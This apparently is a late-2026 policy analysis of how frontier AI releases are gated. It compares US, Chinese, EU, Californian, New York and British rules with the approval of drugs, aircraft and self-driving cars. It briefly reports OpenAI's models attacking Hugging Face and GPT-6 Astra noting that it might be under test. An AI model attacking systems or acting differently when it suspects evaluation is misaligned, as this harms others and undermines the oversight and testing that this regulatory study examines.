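Few of these critics object to the review itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one president holding this power in secret, especially one whose Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In its hypothetical example, officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

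Others worry about competition. Just Security argues that the leading firms may welcome a process based on official discretion because they have the access to influence it and can use it to keep out competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies left outside are unhappy. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

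The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could instead be too weak. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

De Mooy, a policy consultant, proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that developers could tell before the end of a training run whether their model would be covered. Export controls on encryption offer a precedent. The government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy would also publish the criteria for trusted partners. About 100 organisations had approved access in August, and outsiders did not know how officials had chosen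 them.

Under her scheme, each review would have a time limit and end with written reasons for one of a few defined outcomes, from unconditional release to restriction under a named law. If time ran out, the developer could release the model, so officials could not delay a launch by failing to decide. If the evidence was still unclear by then, as some of it was for GPT-6 Astra, officials would have to find a legal ground for a restriction or allow the release.

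### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal of 9 October 2026, mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. Publishing the threshold would not reveal whether officials had applied it correctly.

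The text of the order largely supports this. Several agencies work together to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, but the director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the other officials. If the benchmark understates what Tern can do, the government never asks to see the model, and if it overstates Tern's ability, the developer may spend a month under restrictions for no good reason. The developer might then suspect a mistake, but it could not check the classified test.

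As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for government agencies under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs.

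The Federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. The extra time may be harder to manage. If the assessors needed ten days with Tern after the NSA had finished, they would use a third of the 30-day window or make the developer wait longer. They could avoid most of that by working alongside the NSA, or by checking the benchmark itself once instead of repeating the test for each model.

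The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors under this plan and already funds much of their work. An assessor that relies on the department for income could be reluctant to report that the NSA had got a designation wrong. Having another agency appoint the assessors, or letting them report disagreements to Congress, would reduce that problem without exposing the classified test.

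## What do Britain, the European Union, China and American states require before release?

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires a chatbot to reach published pass marks before the public can use it. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and report the models' risks, and since August 2026 it has been able to order a model off the market. California requires developers to publish safety documents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Britain tests some of the leading models before release, but no law obliges developers to take part.

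### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt organisations that do not offer their systems to the public in China, so a company can use an unfiled model internally indefinitely.

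The provider applies for a filing at the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. The application includes the company's own security assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter registration. The regulator can decline to complete a filing, and a service that needs one cannot lawfully launch without it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed filing.

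The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but applicants have good reason to follow it because their regulator uses it. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The numbers below come from that earlier document.

The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, violations of personal rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each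 of the rest. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 98 in 100 by software, 96 in 100 by hand |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions by hand, and 1,000 for each of two automated checks | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
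| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

If Tern's developer wanted to offer it as a chatbot in China, its staff could draw 1,000 questions and read the answers. Tern would pass that check if no more than 100 answers were unacceptable. It would also have to refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that avoids politics altogether would exceed that limit.

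These pass marks are far more exact than "sufficiently minimise", but the company writes the questions and can mark the answers itself. A fairly poor model could reach 90 per cent if the question bank were easy. Officials reduce this problem by testing models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Moonshot. An employee of one developer said the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass.

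The Chinese test mostly checks what a model will say. The 2024 document urges providers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps with malware or weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. Tern could therefore pass even if it were very good at hacking. The American federal benchmark measures hacking but ignores almost everything on the Chinese list.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

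The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and another for the general-purpose models they can be built on. It classifies tools that rank job applicants as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, credit and policing. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. This is a full release gate, because a system that does not meet the requirements may not go on the market. For most of the sensitive uses, however, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own documentation and quality management, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

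Some systems need assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require this, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "omnibus" that amended the Act in July. A provider can still choose to assess its own biometric system if it applies official technical standards in full. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

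None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The transition rules also let a provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that reaches its first customer in November 2027 could avoid assessment for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

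Under the omnibus, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission will be responsible for it and will assign the work to a notified body, at the provider's expense. For example, OpenAI could need to pass such an assessment before selling a face-recognition system built on one of its models, but not before releasing the model itself.

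Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer of an image generator therefore has to assess whether its safeguards are adequate before launch, but no official has to approve that assessment.

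### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

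The Act says little about how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

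The safety and security chapter starts with a framework similar to those companies were already writing. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers, usually levels of capability, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

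The company then evaluates the model. Under the code, it may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the remaining systemic risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards and assessing the model again, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. This rule is clearer than most companies' own rules, but the company still chooses the tiers and judges whether the risks are acceptable.

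The code is firmer on outside evaluation than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because it normally requires independent evaluation. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

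Before release, the company also writes a *Model Report*. This describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and identifies foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The company must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore first see the evidence on launch day, too late to affect the decision to launch.

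### What the AI Office can do

A developer does not need permission to release a model in Europe, but officials have strong powers after release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also make a provider take a model off the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

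The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission official had told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

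How well the office can use these powers depends on whether it learns of problems and has people to investigate them. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely but would struggle to do so for every major release, especially now that a leading developer may launch two flagship models within three months.

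### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to involve any.

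SB 53 also does not set a result that would stop a launch, and it does not require an official to approve one. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer fails to publish a report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 has some influence over releases because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are in place, releasing the model without them breaks the law. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a vague promise, so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

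SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which China's filing system leaves out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

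*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The argument for starting this way is that AI changes quickly and premature rules could entrench bad policy, so a state should collect evidence first. This is reasonable for a first law, but companies produce most of the evidence, and SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a model and test it before release.

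New York came closer to a true release gate in June 2025, when its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The final version drops the ban, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

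The final RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the office will not decide whether a model can be released. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

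### Britain's voluntary testing

The AI Security Institute has tested advanced models for the British government since November 2023. A developer gives it access before release, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in the safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and the company decides what to do about the findings.

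In a recent evaluation, the British institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The result had no automatic consequence, because the institute has no pass mark and no authority to enforce one, whereas in China a failed test can keep a service offline. The institute now needs a harder test to tell the next models apart.

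The institute's results on GPT-6 Astra showed that testers without legal power can still be useful. Companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them. But the arrangement depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the American government, which has asked companies to withhold models from the institute.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that this was not enough. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of defined thresholds for acceptable risk, legal powers to obtain models, required safety evidence before release, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

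In a speech in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the institute's £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

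The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He worried mainly that Britain could pass such a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models", most of which come from American and Chinese companies. British businesses would lose useful products, and the country would lose tools it needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, Constantin reports. The government would rather seek international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

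This objection has some force. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer might accept terms from the EU that it would refuse from Britain. The institute would also learn less from a compulsory test that no developer submits to than from the voluntary tests it runs now.

But the argument is stronger against a power to block releases than against a duty to provide models for testing. A company that already shares its models with the institute would lose little by having to continue, so the duty would mainly affect a company that wanted to stop. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU is now testing part of this disagreement. If developers keep launching their best models there despite the AI Office's right to examine them, Reynolds's warning will look less convincing, though it could still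 prove right because Britain is a smaller market.

### The rules compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What must happen before release? | Who judges? | On what evidence? | Can officials block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing | The company first, then the internet regulator | Samples of training data, answers and refusals, with numerical pass marks | Yes, by not completing the filing |
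| EU, high-risk systems | Nothing yet; conformity assessment from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Technical documentation and quality management, plus tests in some cases | Once the rules apply, a notified body can refuse a certificate where one is needed; authorities can order withdrawal |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk assessment and mitigation; under the code, also a Model Report | The developer, with the AI Office checking afterwards | The developer's evaluations and, under the code, usually independent ones | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
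| California | A transparency report, and for large developers a published framework | The developer | Summaries of its own risk assessments | No, only penalties for breaking the law |
| New York | Nothing yet; duties similar to California's from 1 January 2027 | The developer, under a new oversight office | The developer's framework and disclosures | No, only penalties for breaking the law |
| Britain | Nothing | The developer, sometimes with advice from the AI Security Institute | Whatever access and information the developer agrees to give | No |

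## What can AI take from the approval of drugs, aircraft and self-driving cars?

In the United States, a company needs federal approval before it can sell a new drug or put a new airliner design into service, and California issues permits for driverless cars in stages. AI regulators could borrow much of how these approval processes work, especially the practice of agreeing on tests before running them. They can borrow less of the tests themselves, because an airliner has a known purpose, while a general-purpose model has no single use.

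Under *approval regulation*, a product may not be sold until a regulator has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes applying this approach to frontier AI, with a structure taken mostly from aviation and partly from medicine.

### New drugs

American drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year, Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. De Mooy's scheme for reviewing AI models has the same default. Congress abolished this default for drugs in 1962, after thalidomide had caused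 birth defects, mostly abroad. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval and has had to show that its drug is effective as well as safe.

| Gate | Who decides | Main evidence | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test in humans | The FDA, which has 30 days to object, and an ethics board | Laboratory and animal studies, and a plan for the trial | Not counted |
| After phase 1 | The company, though the FDA can halt a trial | Safety and dosage in about 20 to 100 people | 52% |
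| After phase 2 | The company, usually after meeting the FDA | First signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 29% |
| After phase 3 | The company, which decides whether to apply | Controlled trials, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients | 58% |
| Marketing approval | The FDA, usually within 6 to 10 months | All the trial results, the label and the manufacturing | 91% |

The percentages come from a 2021 study by BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, and two research firms, which covered nearly 10,000 development programmes. Together, the percentages imply that about one drug in 13 that enters human trials reaches the market.

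The FDA rejects few drugs at the final gate. Companies abandon most failed drugs earlier, sometimes for commercial reasons but often because the drug did not help patients enough. The FDA's veto still affects those decisions, because a company has little reason to pay for a phase 3 trial if it expects the FDA to refuse approval. AI companies run early gates of their own, but in the United States they face no final gate with a published standard, so a weak early result has much smaller consequences for them.

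A drug company also has to name its main *endpoint*, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, before it sees the results. This stops it from searching the data afterwards for whichever measure looks best. The choice of endpoint can still go wrong. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein from patients' brains, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients unconvincing. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. A score on a hacking benchmark is a similar stand-in for whether a model would help cause serious attacks, which is what people care about.

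### New aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a new airliner through *type certification*. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle the *certification basis*, a list of everything the aircraft must be able to do, taken mostly from existing federal rules. For example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes. The FAA writes special conditions for new features that the rules do not cover, including 32 such conditions for the Airbus A380.

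Next, the manufacturer and the FAA match each requirement with a test or an analysis. The manufacturer tests prototypes on the ground and in flight, and the FAA issues a type certificate once it finds that the results show compliance. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate to show that it can keep building the same aircraft, and each finished aeroplane needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can still ground a whole fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 after a panel blew out in flight.

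*Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Type certification could not have prevented the collision, because it tests an aircraft's design and not the traffic around it.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate. At Boeing, employees paid by the company and overseen by the FAA do much of the checking. This arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, so certification concentrated on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the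 tail surface about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those FAA staff. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does delegated work and restricted delegation for critical design features.

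The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing to tell it what to look at. AI evaluators depend on developers in much the same way. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's scores and incident reports to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. The MAX case also shows that an update can look smaller to a regulator than it is.

### Self-driving cars

California divides the approval of self-driving cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company can carry paying passengers.

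For the first permit, a company needs trained drivers and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. To remove the driver, it must also have a remote link to each car, a plan for dealing with police and emergency crews, and a description of where and when the car can drive itself. For public use, the company submits test results and certifies that the car is safe within those limits. The DMV does not run its own driving test, so it depends heavily on what the company reports.

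In August 2023, the commission let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The last gate had not prevented this failure, but Cruise had only a few hundred cars in the city, and the state could take them off the road in a day.

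Waymo also applies its own gates. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company decides again whether its cars are ready before they drive in a new environment or under different conditions. After approval, it monitors whether the cars still meet the metrics used in that decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2025) sets out twelve criteria for releasing a new version of the driving software, including predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car gets in other people's way.

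Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In reconstructions of serious crashes published in 2022, the software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent. AI companies could usefully copy this kind of pass mark, because it stays the same from one release to the next. OpenAI, by contrast, appears to have judged GPT-6.2 Astra largely against its own previous model.

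By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had in the same cities. But its software still passed the release gates with a fault that let cars drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled it in December 2025.

### Four conditions, applied to AI

The staged approval of drugs, aircraft and self-driving cars works as well as it does because the product has a defined use, the tests have a measurable endpoint, the product stays much the same after approval, and a regulator can refuse it.

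The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, and Waymo approves its software for particular streets and weather. Tern might help one customer write code and another interpret a blood test, and no regulator could list everything people will ask of it. One solution is to test for specific harms instead of uses. Another is to approve a setting, such as use by twelve security firms under contract. *Certified Safe* proposes deployment categories of this kind, with fewer requirements on bias, for instance, if only trusted employees will use the model. Both solutions are workable, but a model that has passed tests for cyberattack and weapons is not thereby "safe", and a regulator would have to be careful not to let the developer advertise it as such. (Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions.)

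A measurable endpoint is the hardest requirement for AI to meet. A drug trial can count deaths, and California can count crashes, but the worst harms from AI are supposed to be too rare to wait for and count. Aviation has the same problem. The FAA expects catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is far more than any test programme could fly. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the known failure rates of components, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how a large model fails. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

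Changes after approval are easier to handle. A drug stays the same once it is on the market, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and so do makers of medical devices that use AI. For those devices, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer states in advance what it will change and how it will test the result, and it needs new approval only for changes outside the plan. Tern's developer could use a similar plan for routine updates, but new tools or much greater autonomy would need a new review.

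Whether to give a regulator the power to refuse a release is mainly a political choice. China's internet regulator has that power, and the EU's AI Office can withdraw a model after release. In the United States, officials improvised the power in June 2026 by using export controls. The 737 MAX case shows that the power achieves little without good information, but the drug figures suggest that a credible veto changes what companies do long before a regulator uses it.

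### A certification process for models

*Certified Safe* adapts the aviation sequence to AI, in a process run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. In the first of its five phases, a developer consults the agency informally and reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. Only models that would take more than 10²⁶ operations to train continue to the later phases.

Before training a model, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model and its intended deployment, gives a training timeline, and predicts how the model will score at fixed points during training, with a margin of error. It must also have safety measures and secure data centres in place. A board of independent experts and officials checks all this, and the developer can't start training until the board is satisfied.

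During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against its predictions. Suppose it expected Tern to solve 40 to 50 per cent of the hacking tasks by the halfway point and Tern solves 65. The developer must then revise its predictions, and if the new ones are of much greater ability, it must also tighten security. In an extreme case the board can stop training. The developer has good reason to predict accurately, because it risks a pause if it underestimates the model's ability and ends up paying for unnecessary protections if it overestimates it. The process measures how well the developer understands its own model, which few other gates do.

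Meanwhile, the agency draws up a certification basis for Tern, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement. The developer runs the experiments in the fourth phase. If Tern meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card that lists who may use it and under what safeguards. In the last phase, the developer keeps up the required monitoring, and the agency can order a recall.

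The plan does not propose a list of requirements, which is a large gap. It says that each requirement should be specific and demonstrable and that the list should be comprehensive. Aviation authorities wrote their requirements over decades, often after crashes. The document acknowledges this, and also that a developer could falsify results or quietly deploy a model internally before approval.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation, applied in a simple way, would suit frontier models. They thought the regulated product was hard to define, since a model, a version with new tools and an app built on it may all behave differently. They added that the FDA can usually estimate how likely a side effect is, but for some dangers of AI nobody knows the odds or even the full range of outcomes. A model can also harm people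 who never used it, for example by helping someone attack a hospital network, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. And because the work is divided among those who train, adapt, host and build on a model, it isn't obvious who should apply for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell left approval open as an option. They expected governments to learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests, and it seems right to read their objections in that light. One objection, the spread of harm, is a reason for stricter control before release, because the victims never agreed to the risk. Their doubts about the product and the harms are more serious. Testers have since become much better at measuring hacking ability, so an approval test for cyberattack is more plausible than in 2024. A test for misalignment is still hard to design.

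### The proposals of 2026

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing the deployment, and perhaps the development, of frontier models. By late 2026, two of the largest developers were publicly asking for something close to this.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model, but only if one of those four risks was unacceptable.

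Third Way, a centrist American think tank, made its case for mandatory vetting in August in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). Sexton observes that the White House already decides which models reach the market, but without a proper process. The June directive against Claude Fable 5 came after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. Sexton wants an independent evaluation before launch to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

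The memo proposes two possible gatekeepers. One is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could use classified information more easily but would be exposed to White House interference. The other is a new kind of licensed private auditor, called an *independent verification organisation* in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. A model could therefore be released unless somebody objected, much as a drug could between 1938 and 1962.

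Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still opposes a general pause. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block internal training, internal deployment and public releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This is a gate on internal use, which most laws now in force barely cover.

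OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is vaguer. It proposes shared thresholds and would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. It also calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence can exceed people. One yardstick it proposes is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A common yardstick would help because companies' thresholds now differ so much. But OpenAI does not say where the first threshold should lie or what evidence would be enough to pass it, and perplexity would indicate only when a check was due. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is harsh, but it is difficult to refute because the proposal gives no numbers.

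None of these proposals has become law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the incoming Congress want to regulate AI heavily but would have to get past a presidential veto. He hopes this will lead to lighter regulation. There is more agreement that the present arrangement is bad. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it a serious problem that officials can use powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, and wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

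### Would approval take too long?

The FDA's final review alone usually takes six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of that length would often end after the developer had replaced the model. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that Americans couldn't get until June 2026, years after Europeans and Asians began using it. Amodei wants an FAA for AI, but he complains in the same essay that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

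The best reply is that drug trials take years mostly because testers have to wait to see what happens in patients' bodies, whereas they can run thousands of trials of an AI model in a day. *Certified Safe* also proposes saving time by having the agency and the developer plan the experiments during the months of training. The FDA's reviews became much faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines.

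A few weeks therefore seems achievable for a criterion with good tests, such as hacking, but less realistic for alignment, which is much harder to test. Delay also does harm when the people waiting are trying to repair software, so there is a strong case for giving vetted defenders early access.

Amodei's waiting period is intended to cause delay. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates with high uncertainty that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He considers this useful but too short.

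### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In September, he had told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The charge is that large companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow but their smaller rivals can't.

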